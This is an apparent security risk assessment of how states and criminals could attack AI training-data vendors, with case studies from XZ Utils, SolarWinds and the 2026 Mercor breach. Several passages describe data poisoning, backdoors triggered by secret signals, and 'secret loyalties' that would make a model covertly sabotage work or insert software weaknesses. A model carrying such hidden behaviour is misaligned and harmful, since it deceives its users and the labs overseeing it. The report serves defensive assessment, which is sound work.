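Whoever attacked XZ Utils became a trusted contributor to the software instead of breaking in. XZ Utils is a free compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and for years one unpaid volunteer maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer to share control. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one containing a back door that could have given whoever was behind it access to a great many servers. A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found it a month later after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. By then only a few versions of Linux, mostly experimental ones, had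 included it. The attacker's patience and skill led many people to suspect a state, but nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

States have kept using suppliers since then. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. They had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers, and altered that software to misdirect Bybit's money while working normally for other customers. From June 2025, attackers who had broken into the company hosting the website of Notepad++, a free text editor, sent tampered updates to selected users. The editor's developer disclosed this in February 2026 and said several independent researchers thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible.

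### What the chosen suppliers had in common

These cases suggest that a state looks for a supplier that has a trusted channel to its customers, serves many customers the state might want to reach, and is less well defended than they are. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

In every case, customers accepted the altered software because it came from their usual source, which they trusted. This is partly true by definition, because an attack that didn't exploit such trust would not count as a supply-chain attack.

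Who a supplier's customers are seems to matter more than how many it has. The SVR ignored more than 99 percent of the organisations it could have entered, and the Bybit thieves wanted only one customer. A long customer list helps a state whose targets are scattered across many industries, because more of those targets will be on the list. It also lets an attacker like the one behind NotPetya destroy more.

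There is less evidence that attackers choose suppliers for their weak defences. M.E.Doc fits that explanation well. Rascagneres and Maynor (2017), who presented the investigation at a security conference, said that there were several ways to break into its servers and that doing so would have been trivial. XZ Utils depended on one tired volunteer. But nobody knows how the SVR entered SolarWinds, so it is unclear whether the company was an easier target than a government agency. Ramakrishna, the head of SolarWinds, argued in his testimony that any company would struggle against a state using its full resources. That may be true, but his position gave him a reason to say it.

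The pattern also reflects only attacks that were discovered, two of them through luck or a victim's unusual skill. Thousands of companies meet all three conditions, yet no state is known to have attacked them. Meeting the conditions makes a supplier a suitable target but is weak evidence that an attack is likely. States can also reach their targets without altering what a supplier delivers. GAO's 2022 review covers a second campaign, in which hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security entered customers' own servers by exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software.

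Large annotation vendors fit the condition about customers very well. Mercor and Surge have only a handful of frontier labs as clients, but a state interested in frontier AI would probably want to reach nearly all of them. It would not have to pick its targets from 18,000 organisations, as the SolarWinds attackers did. A small environment company with one client could still attract a state that wanted that client, as Safe did. It is reasonable to presume that a young company has weaker defences, but this is unproven, as it was with SolarWinds. Annotation vendors fit the condition about a trusted channel least well, because a lab does not simply install what a vendor sends.

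### How training data differs from a software update

| | Altered software update | Altered training data |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer does with it | Installs it, usually on trust | Tests it, mixes it with other data and may reject it |
| When it takes effect | Once a computer runs it, or after a delay the attacker sets | Only if the lab trains a model on it |
| How well the attacker can predict the effect | Well, since the same code does much the same thing everywhere | Poorly, since the effect depends on the lab's model, other data and training settings |
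| How the attacker learns whether it worked | The altered program can report back | The attacker has to try the finished model |
| When the attacker can choose victims | After delivery, one at a time | Before delivery, or later by using a secret signal |
| What an investigator finds | Code that may have no innocent purpose | Items that may look like honest mistakes |
| How the customer repairs the damage | Installs a corrected version | Finds the bad data and retrains the model |

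The unpredictability is a serious obstacle. In October 2019 the SVR could check that its method worked on the real product. Someone tampering with a vendor's data can test the attack on a freely available model, but the lab's model will be different, and small changes can ruin the attack. A change of writing style alone made one of Hu and colleagues' backdoors fail almost every time. If the lab sells access to the finished model, the attacker can at least test the backdoor by entering the secret signal, but may never learn whether it works if the lab keeps the model for internal use.

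The back door in Orion gave the SVR a way into customers' networks, where it could read their files and email, but a false preference label gives nobody access to a lab's computers. It can only change how a model behaves, so the attacker benefits only if the model later does something they want, such as obeying a hidden instruction while working for a government ministry. A state that wants a lab's files therefore has little reason to tamper with labels.

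Training environments are an exception because they are software. A lab that buys a simulated office runs the vendor's programs on computers it owns or rents, and malicious code in those programs could attack the computers directly, much as the Orion update did. Labs have good reason to isolate environments, since a model in training may try almost anything inside one, but an assessor should check that they do. The assessor should also treat a company that sells environments as a software supplier as well as a data supplier.

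An attacker who alters training data also has less control over who is affected. The SVR exposed 18,000 organisations and then chose its victims from among them. Altered data goes into a model that may serve millions of people, and the attacker can't later switch the change off for most of them. A backdoor is closest to the SVR's approach, because the model behaves normally until someone supplies the signal. Shifting the opinions a model expresses affects everyone who asks about the subject, so many more people could notice.

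Altered labels would also act more slowly than NotPetya, which spread through the M.E.Doc update system in a little over three hours. They could not cause sudden damage on that scale, because a lab would first have to train a model on them, test it and release it. A state that wanted quick disruption could wipe the vendor's files to delay its orders. That would be expensive for the vendor, but the damage would not spread to the labs through the labels.

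### Evidence and repair

CrowdStrike could easily show that the tool it found at SolarWinds was malicious, because no honest programmer would have had a reason to write it. The tool waited for the company to build its Orion software, replaced one file and checked that the replacement would not cause an error. An investigator looking at a wrong preference label has much less evidence of malice, because honest annotators also get labels wrong.

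How innocent the tampering looks depends on what the attacker changed. A single reversed preference can easily pass for a mistake, and even a few hundred may if they are spread among many annotators. Carelessness would not easily explain 250 demonstrations that contain the same odd phrase and comply with the same kind of harmful request. Changes to rubrics and automatic graders fall in between. An investigator can compare them with earlier versions and see exactly what changed, but may not be able to tell a deliberate loophole from a bug, because bugs in graded tasks are common.

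A break-in may leave better evidence than the altered data does. At M.E.Doc, server records showed that someone had used an administrator's stolen login and changed the update server's settings, although investigators had no records for April and May. If an outsider enters a vendor's systems and edits finished work, similar records may reveal it. An annotator who submits bad work through an ordinary account leaves only ordinary work records. A state that wants to be able to deny involvement is therefore safer using an annotator than breaking in, though an annotator would usually reach far fewer items.

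Customers' copies are also useful evidence. When the SVR removed its code from SolarWinds' systems, the code remained in the updates that customers had already downloaded. Similarly, if an attacker altered a dataset and later restored the originals at the vendor, a lab that had kept the dataset it bought would still have the altered items. The lab and the vendor could compare their copies, but only if both had kept them and someone thought to check.

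Repairing a model is probably harder than repairing software. Ramakrishna says SolarWinds provided fixes within three days of learning of the attack, and other companies found a way to disable the back door remotely, though customers the SVR had already hacked faced a much longer clean-up. A lab would have to identify the bad items, work out which models had trained on them, and either retrain those models or try to train the behaviour out. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, clean post-training failed to remove the behaviour.

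### Patience and reading

The XZ Utils attack method would be easy to use against annotation vendors, which routinely give work to people they have never met. Jia Tan contributed to the project for about a year and a half before publishing a new version, and for more than two years before releasing the back door. The annotator Katya started work within weeks of being interviewed. A new annotator controls far less than Jia Tan eventually did, but may be asked to review other people's work after doing good work for long enough.

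The months the SVR spent reading SolarWinds' email and files are even more relevant to annotation vendors. The SVR was mostly preparing, because it wanted information on the customers' networks. At an annotation vendor, the files themselves may be what a state wants. An attacker could copy them without changing anything or entering a customer's network, which is where FireEye caught the SVR. The attacker might therefore stay hidden for longer than the SVR did, and the labs would see nothing wrong with the data they received.

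## Why a state would or would not go through a data vendor

A state that compromised an annotation vendor would most likely do it for theft, sabotage or influence. Theft here includes learning the labs' plans, sabotage means degrading a rival's models or planting backdoors in them, and influence means shifting the opinions that models express. There is good evidence that states want AI know-how and some evidence that they want influence over chatbots, but the case for sabotage is mostly theoretical. Very little of the evidence concerns vendors, so an assessor also has to ask whether a state would need to go through one.

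### Theft

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The companies allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models, and the agencies objected only to distilling another developer's model in violation of its terms of use.

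SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports allegations that the companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, using fraudulent accounts and resellers that hid who was asking. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. DeepSeek wanted legal expertise, written-out reasoning and the ability to carry out tasks with software, while Moonshot wanted software engineering and mathematics. American labs pay annotation vendors to teach many of the same skills, so copied answers can partly replace a vendor's demonstrations. The agencies called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the value of the copied data.

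The agencies were much more cautious about the Chinese state. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them. SecureWorld adds that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state directed them. The advisory is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies want American know-how, but weaker evidence that Chinese intelligence collects it for them. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The embassy had already dismissed a similar White House memo as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

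The House Select Committee on China went further than the agencies in April, when its *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) called distillation "state-adjacent, and strategically directed". Its best evidence comes from the labs. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts. The committee's argument for a state role is less direct. It found that resellers' traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which must cooperate with Chinese intelligence, and concluded that the state could read all of it. That would give the state an opportunity, but doesn't show that it planned anything. The committee was also arguing for a list of bills, and it acknowledges using "steal" for some conduct that existing law may not forbid.

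In a second report, published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee found that American companies help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Those sales are legal, so a state whose companies can buy the data has less need to steal it.

Two criminal cases provide firmer evidence about theft. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) describes how Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, spent about five years gathering aircraft engine designs and other secrets from American and French companies by recruiting insiders and coordinating hackers. A jury convicted Xu in 2021. In January 2026, another jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Ding had taken more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a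 start-up in China. Xu's case shows that Chinese intelligence will work for years to get commercial designs. Ding's case shows that people steal AI secrets for China, though he also stood to profit personally.

At a Select Committee hearing in June 2026, David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a Chinese campaign combining hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and commercial investment. Other witnesses and some members of Congress accepted that Beijing's efforts need checking, but urged restraint because they thought that suspecting students and researchers of Chinese descent would make the US less secure. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer", according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026). The warning applies to vendors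 too, because a vendor that treats an annotator's ancestry as a sign of espionage would wrong many people and could still miss a spy of another background. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the intelligence agencies should do more to protect AI companies (Defense One, 2026).

These cases all involve labs, their models or other industries, but several developments could make vendors more attractive targets. One is that labs sometimes withhold strong models from the public. Lohn told a congressional commission in April (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026) that China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos to know what it could do, because it was not available for testing. An annotator who grades an unreleased model's answers can see some of what it can do, and stealing those answers from a vendor may be easier than stealing the model.

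Labs are also learning to corrupt the answers that copiers collect. Lohn says that leaked Anthropic code included a routine for poisoning models trained to copy its product. The three agencies recommend secretly giving suspected copiers worse answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models might not keep their abilities as such defences improve. Finished demonstrations in a vendor's files probably wouldn't be corrupted in this way, so better protection for models could lead some thieves to target vendors instead, though there is no public sign of this yet.

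A vendor also holds knowledge that is hard to get by questioning a model. Lohn compares AI know-how with the machines that print advanced chips, which are difficult to build and keep running even with stolen designs, because the designs don't include the engineers' experience. As companies write down how they work so that AI can use it, a thief can copy more of that experience, including a vendor's grading rules. Those rules may be especially useful to China. Dagher quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one.

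### Sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states would sabotage each other's AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI (McKay, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*).

Hendrycks and colleagues consider what could happen if a state built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. If the state had sole control of the AI, it might develop weapons no rival could match, or find every hidden nuclear submarine and so weaken its rivals' ability to strike back. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way. They could use anything from covert operations that degrade training runs to attacks on data centres. If every state expects such a response,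 none will dare to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

A state could covertly degrade a training run by tampering with a vendor's data, but this fits the theory badly. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and a state that revealed its access to a vendor would soon lose that access. Altered data also works slowly, if at all, while a state that thought a rival was about to win would want to stop it quickly. Tampering seems better suited to slowing a rival down over several years than to preventing domination.

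Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks most of the features that make nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so it is unclear which advance should trigger an attack. States may not be able to see what a rival is building or tell who attacked them. A successful attack might only cause a delay, because the victim can rebuild or train elsewhere. The attacker would also risk war. Wildeford and Delaney mention that in 2018 the US government left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

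A commenter on their article proposes a clearer trigger, a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without people. The commenter argues that this process would probably take months, giving rivals time to notice and disrupt it. The commenter also counts stealing a model as sabotage, since it reduces the leader's advantage. If so, a state that feared falling behind could copy a vendor's files instead of corrupting them, with much less risk of war.

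AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the claim that states have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* replies that mutual sabotage would not settle into a Nash equilibrium (where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy) and would make miscalculation more likely. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what deterrence by sabotage would need in order to work. Such schemes depend partly on outsiders being able to detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. A state could still quietly sabotage a rival without hoping to deter anyone, but these objections weaken the best argument that it would want to.

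China's current aims further weaken the case for sabotage. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a practical tool and are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. Lohn likewise thinks that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems while China is racing to get cheap, good-enough models used everywhere. A government has less reason to sabotage an AI project if it doesn't expect any one project to decide the world's future. This could change quickly if Beijing began to expect that.

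Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, expects sabotage anyway. He cites a researcher who got a backdoor into DeepSeek's R1 model by changing text on the public internet, and asks what a well-funded team with insider access could do. He also describes "secret loyalties", meaning hidden training that makes a model work for an attacker without needing a signal each time. Such a model might put weaknesses in important software or deliberately do poor work on projects that would help the US. The damage would be very serious if the American military relied on the model.

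The R1 case suggests that tampering takes few resources, but Mahmood gives no example of China tampering with an American model. He also says that a few hundred items could probably poison even the largest models, which goes beyond what Souly and colleagues found with smaller models and a very simple backdoor. Secret loyalties are still largely theoretical. His evidence is a good reason for labs to check their data, but it is little help in judging how likely China is to tamper with it.

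Suspicious behaviour in a model can also have an innocent explanation. Lohn mentions a CrowdStrike finding that a DeepSeek model writes less secure code when told it is working for Tibetans or Uyghurs. This may be deliberate, but it could also be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. According to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026), a newsletter summary of Rest of World's reporting, nobody has publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. If Chinese developers have not visibly put backdoors in models they fully control, there is little reason to assume that Chinese agents are already putting them in American ones.

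### Influence

Russia provides the clearest example of an attempt to reach chatbots. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. In 2024 Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference, traced the network to a web company in Crimea. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites attract few human readers and are awkward to use, so the group suggested that they might be meant for the software that collects text for AI models.

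In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested the effect by putting 15 false claims from the network to ten leading chatbots. It worded each claim as an innocent question, a leading question and a request from someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about 33 percent of the 450 answers and corrected it in about 48 percent. NewsGuard also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who had told a meeting there that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. At least some people promoting the Kremlin's views therefore have this goal.

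Later research found much less. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, writing in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in August 2025, tested four chatbots and found false claims in 5 percent of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8 percent. In most of those cases the chatbot warned that the source was unreliable or disputed. The references mostly appeared when a question concerned a topic that few reliable outlets had covered. The researchers blamed these gaps in information and found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models.

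In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British research organisation, reported that 18 percent of chatbots' answers to 300 questions about the war in Ukraine cited sources linked to the Russian state. Chatbots cited these sources more often when the questions were loaded than when they were neutral. This is a different measure from NewsGuard's, because a chatbot can cite a state outlet without repeating a lie. The gap between NewsGuard's 33 percent and Alyukov's 5 percent is probably due in large part to how the questions were chosen and worded.

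None of these figures shows that the network changed a model's training. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so they can find a Pravda page without having been trained on it. A state that wants to exploit these searches can publish more pages, which is cheap and usually legal. Someone working through a vendor would have to get false answers or altered labels into a private delivery. A few of these would probably be enough only on obscure subjects, which not many people ask a model about.

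China may also prefer to offer datasets openly. AInauten's *China Wants Its Data to Power the World's A.I*, a brief news summary, reports that Beijing wants foreign developers to train on Chinese datasets, which would carry its political framing into their chatbots. The summary is thin evidence, but the approach makes sense because a lab that chooses a free dataset for its usefulness takes in its contents without anyone having to break in or bribe an annotator.

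### Legal pressure on a vendor

A government with legal power over a vendor may be able to order it to hand over data. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. When the US Federal Communications Commission stopped China Telecom from operating in the US in 2021, it called the company "highly likely to be forced to comply" with Chinese government requests. That was a prediction based partly on the law, not evidence of a particular order.

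An American vendor can still have people or files within reach of Chinese law. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, gives the example of Sapien, which is headquartered in San Francisco and employs many annotators in China. The Chinese government attracts annotation companies with low-interest loans and cheap offices, which it could threaten to withdraw. A lab assessing a vendor should find out where the staff work and where the vendor stores each client's data, because the registered address is a poor guide to either.

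Hovde, who works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks that US labs can safely buy from foreign vendors under two conditions. The vendor must gain more from a reputation for good data than from obeying its government, and the US must not come to depend on it for an important kind of data. The second condition is sensible, since a government could otherwise delay American work by blocking deliveries. The first is less reassuring, because a company that values its reputation may still have to obey a legal order, particularly if the order is secret and the client never learns of it. Whether the vendor could refuse such an order would be a more useful test than whether it has a reason to.

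A state that can legally compel a vendor would probably use that power to copy data rather than alter it. A manager ordered to hand over files can copy them with little help. To alter a delivery convincingly, the vendor would need people who understand the task and its quality checks, and any of them could reveal the tampering. If a lab later found the changes, it would also know which company had supplied the data.

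### Reasons to choose another route

The best argument against worrying about vendors is that states have easier ways to get most of what vendors hold. Anyone who can open an account can query a released model, and the September advisory describes people copying models who switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. Chinese labs also buy from some of the same American vendors, so Chinese officials could ask those labs to show them a vendor's rubrics and training environments. States can also hire researchers, who bring experience that no stolen file contains, and Lohn describes how China recruits them through the Thousand Talents Program.

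A state can also attack the lab directly. According to Mahmood, OpenAI reported in 2024 that a Chinese group, SweetSpecter, had targeted it with deceptive emails. A successful intrusion into a lab could provide model weights, training code and experimental results, which are worth far more than one vendor's instructions. It would also show what data the lab had bought from a vendor and how it had decided to use that data.

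These alternatives don't provide everything a vendor could. Questioning a model doesn't reveal what its developer will order next, and a Chinese lab that buys from Mercor or Surge doesn't receive another client's instructions. A new employee knows only the projects they worked on. A lab holds its own instructions to vendors, but it probably guards them better than a young vendor does, and one vendor may hold instructions from several labs. The leading cyber powers can run many operations at once, so they could attack both a lab and its vendors. Lohn thinks AI could increase the number of targets that China can pursue, though he calls the risk more hypothetical than realised so far.

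Alternatives weaken the case for tampering much more, because its results are so hard to predict. A state can release text on the internet, as in the R1 case, without going through a vendor. If the aim is to slow an American lab, stealing from it and selling a cheap rival product may do as much damage and leave the state with a useful product. Tampering could also harm China's own labs, which train on the answers of American models, so a general decline in those models would affect the data they copy. A well-hidden backdoor might not spread this way, because ordinary answers would contain neither the signal nor the hidden behaviour.

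Discovery would also hurt the state. Governments expect one another to spy, and the public response to theft has mostly been accusations, prosecutions and proposed trade restrictions. Deliberate damage to a model used in hospitals, banks or the military could bring much harsher retaliation. China might lose an important supplier even if only theft were discovered, because the discovery would give a strong new argument to members of Congress who want to stop American data companies from selling to Chinese labs.

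A state that sabotages data through a vendor can hope to avoid blame, especially if it uses an annotator whose work looks careless. But when the source of the damage is uncertain, the victim might also blame the state for someone else's attack or an honest mistake, and respond as if the state had done the damage deliberately. States that avoid open sabotage in peacetime might accept this risk during a war or a crisis over Taiwan, so an assessment of sabotage goes out of date sooner than an assessment of theft.

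### Chinese labs face the same question

A Chinese lab that buys from an American vendor has as much reason to worry as an American lab with a vendor in China. The US government wants to know what Chinese labs can do and what they plan, and an order for training data gives clues to both. The vendor is subject to American law, so an agency might not need to break in.

A government can get business records openly. For the November congressional report, investigators requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and reviewed internal records of how the companies evaluated Chinese models. A committee could ask data vendors for similar records about their Chinese customers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has also let the government secretly compel communications companies to help intelligence agencies collect foreigners'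 messages, though it is unclear whether a data vendor would count as such a company. A vendor that wants military contracts might also cooperate without an order.

In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, publicly warned on the social network WeChat about "data poisoning", or tampering with training data. It cited research in which false text making up 0.01 percent of the training data increased a model's harmful output by 11.2 percent, and 0.001 percent increased it by 7.2 percent. The ministry mentioned risks to finance, public safety and health. Its figures come from a particular kind of experiment and do not predict the effect on every model, but the warning shows that Chinese security officials take the threat seriously.

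Chinese officials may take the risk of tampering with AI models more seriously than their American counterparts. Lohn argues that a government so concerned with controlling information is well aware that developers can build their own views, or hidden triggers, into a model. He sees that fear in China's rules for its AI companies. Hovde reports that Chinese developers can face requirements to use data processed in mainland China. According to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, a security warning about Western models could lead to further restrictions on using them in China. The government is also concerned about data leaving the country. According to Dagher, China's commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) about limiting exports of their important training data.

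There is no public evidence that an American agency has tampered with a vendor's deliveries to a Chinese lab. A lack of evidence should count equally for both countries, since an assessor who assumes that China must be poisoning American data because it has the motive and the means would have to assume the same about the US. Because of the legal position, the most serious route against a Chinese lab is probably pressure on an American vendor, whereas an American lab using the same vendor should worry more about intrusion and infiltration by China.

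### Ratings

These ratings assume a large American vendor that serves several frontier labs, in peacetime at the end of 2026. The state is China for theft and sabotage and Russia for influence, because the evidence of motive is strongest for those pairings. Capability, intent and targeting use NIST's scales. The intent column describes what the state would want if it pursued the goal, and the last column shows, as a separate judgement, how likely the state is to try this through a vendor in the next few years.

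| Goal | Capability | Intent | Targeting of vendors | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Very high | Moderate | Moderate | Likely |
| Sabotage | High | High | Low | Unlikely, but could rise quickly in a crisis |
| Influence | High | Moderate | Very low | Very unlikely |

Theft gets only a moderate rating for intent because a spy wants information, not damage. The targeting rating of "likely" is uncertain because there is no public case of a state infiltrating a data vendor. The rating is based on the value of the files and on China's years of pursuing commercial secrets in other industries. A state can also easily identify the largest vendors.

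The capability rating for sabotage is lower because sabotage takes more than access. Russia's rating for influence would also fall if the aim were to shift a model's views on a subject that many honest annotators cover. Both ratings would need revising if investigators found deliberate changes in the data a vendor delivered, since one confirmed case would be stronger evidence than most of the theory.

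A small vendor with one client should usually get a lower theft-risk rating, unless that client's work is secret or has military value. North Korea needs a separate assessment because the remote workers it places in foreign companies are mainly there to earn money. They might still get access to valuable data, and could later sell it or send it home.

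## Criminal groups and the 2026 Mercor breach

In March 2026, criminals broke into Mercor, one of the largest annotation vendors. They got in through LiteLLM, a free program that developers use to connect their own software to AI services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. There is no public case of a state breaking into an annotation vendor. The Mercor breach is the best available evidence of what outsiders take from a vendor, although many of the details come from the thieves or from people suing Mercor.

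### From a security scanner to Mercor

The attack began with Trivy, a free tool that scans software for security flaws. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP misused an automated account to publish a tampered version of Trivy, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy when preparing releases, and they had not restricted their release system to a version they knew to be safe. That system also held the passwords for publishing LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the tampered scanner let the attackers take those passwords.

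The attackers published the first of two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March at 10:39 UTC. PyPI, the public library that distributes such programs, blocked both after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malicious versions searched any computer that installed them for passwords and access keys and sent these to the attackers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the release to 27 March, as does one of the first lawsuits, but LiteLLM's date is more reliable and fits Mercor's own account.

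Mercor told affected annotators in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March. The malicious versions were available for less than an hour, but stolen passwords keep working until someone changes them.

Mercor confirmed the breach on 31 March. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracked the campaign, says Mercor was the first organisation to admit publicly that TeamPCP's attacks had affected it. By then someone using the name of Lapsus$, an older extortion group that usually tricks people into revealing their login details, had claimed to hold about four terabytes of Mercor's data. They published samples, which Nolan (2026) describes as apparent Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. They then began auctioning the data, according to The Next Web.

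Nobody has publicly established who took the files. The threat used the Lapsus$ name, but this is weak evidence because anyone can use it. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the evidence points to TeamPCP. The two groups may also have worked together, as researchers at the security firm Wiz suspected, in which case TeamPCP could have supplied the stolen passwords while Lapsus$ handled the extortion.

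Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. GRC Report says Anthropic was also reviewing its exposure, although The Next Web found no public comment from the company.

Contractors started suing on 1 April. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported at least seven class actions by 23 April. One complaint also alleged that Mercor had gathered background checks on applicants and shared them with partners in violation of federal regulations, according to an article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A vendor that suffers a theft may therefore also have to defend its ordinary business practices in court.

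### What the thieves took

On 25 June, Mercor (2026) announced that its investigation was complete. The table compares its findings with what the attackers and the people suing Mercor have said.

| Information | Confirmed by Mercor | Claimed or alleged by others |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' personal data | The intruder downloaded some, including sensitive data on a "very limited subset" of experts | A 211-gigabyte user database, about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, and over 40,000 people's names and Social Security numbers |
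| Clients' information | "Very limited" impact | Some clients' datasets and details of secret projects |
| Mercor's source code | No finding published | 939 gigabytes |
| Internal messages | No finding published | Slack messages and support tickets, with samples |
| Mercor's employees | No data affected | Some lawsuits allege that employees' data was lost |

The two accounts of personal data differ less than they appear to. Mercor has nearly five million experts, so 40,000 people would be a very limited subset, about 0.8 percent, though the theft of their data would still be serious.

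It is much less clear what the thieves learned about the labs. Mercor says its systems held little customer information because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. This is plausible, since OpenAI has such a platform. But project managers still need somewhere to discuss what a client wants, and the published samples appear to include messages and tickets. A few messages explaining how a lab wants answers graded could be more useful to a rival than terabytes of interviews.

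The attackers' own list gives some support to Mercor's account. By size, nearly three quarters of the data they claim to have taken is interview recordings and identity documents, and client datasets are not among the main categories. Nolan describes the reports of stolen datasets as unconfirmed. The labs probably know more, because Mercor gave each customer the findings relevant to that customer.

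No source on the breach reports altered training data. Mercor's statement and letter describe information that the intruder reached or downloaded, but they don't mention any changes or whether investigators looked for them. A password that lets someone read a file often lets them edit it too, and the intruder had up to a week. A lab that received work from Mercor during or soon after that week had good reason to check it against earlier copies.

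### Mercor after the breach

Mercor said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it over the previous few months. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's pause. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* still described the pause as indefinite in July, and Dina wrote that month that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab, or Meta may have quietly resumed some work.

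Mercor kept growing after the breach, and in November investors valued it at twice as much as they had before the attack. This is weak evidence that the labs found little cause for alarm, because a lab can't recover stolen information by changing vendors and may have no other source of experts on the same scale.

Mercor's repairs after the breach include checking all the outside software it relies on, regularly changing passwords and access keys, and monitoring its systems around the clock. Some of these measures were probably missing or weaker in March, which supports the presumption that a young vendor defends itself less well than its clients do.

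### How criminals can make money from a vendor

A thief can use stolen passwords and access keys to enter another company, as TeamPCP did when it moved from Trivy to LiteLLM, or sell them. Keys to AI services are also valuable because a buyer can use them to run expensive models at the victim's expense.

Extortion is probably worth more than selling stolen data. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $3.4 million a day, so an attacker who locked its systems for a week could delay nearly $24 million of business. An attacker can also pressure a vendor by copying its files, because clients expect secrecy and may leave, as Meta did. A vendor that pays gets only the thief's promise to delete the files. Mercor did not mention a ransom in its June statement. The reported auction suggests that the group had not received the payment it wanted, or hoped to be paid twice.

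TeamPCP has said publicly that it plans to work with extortion groups against many of the companies it has reached. Nolan compares this plan to a 2023 campaign in which the ransomware group Cl0p exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and breached hundreds of organisations at once. Cl0p's extortion attempts lasted months, and the breaches affected nearly 100 million people.

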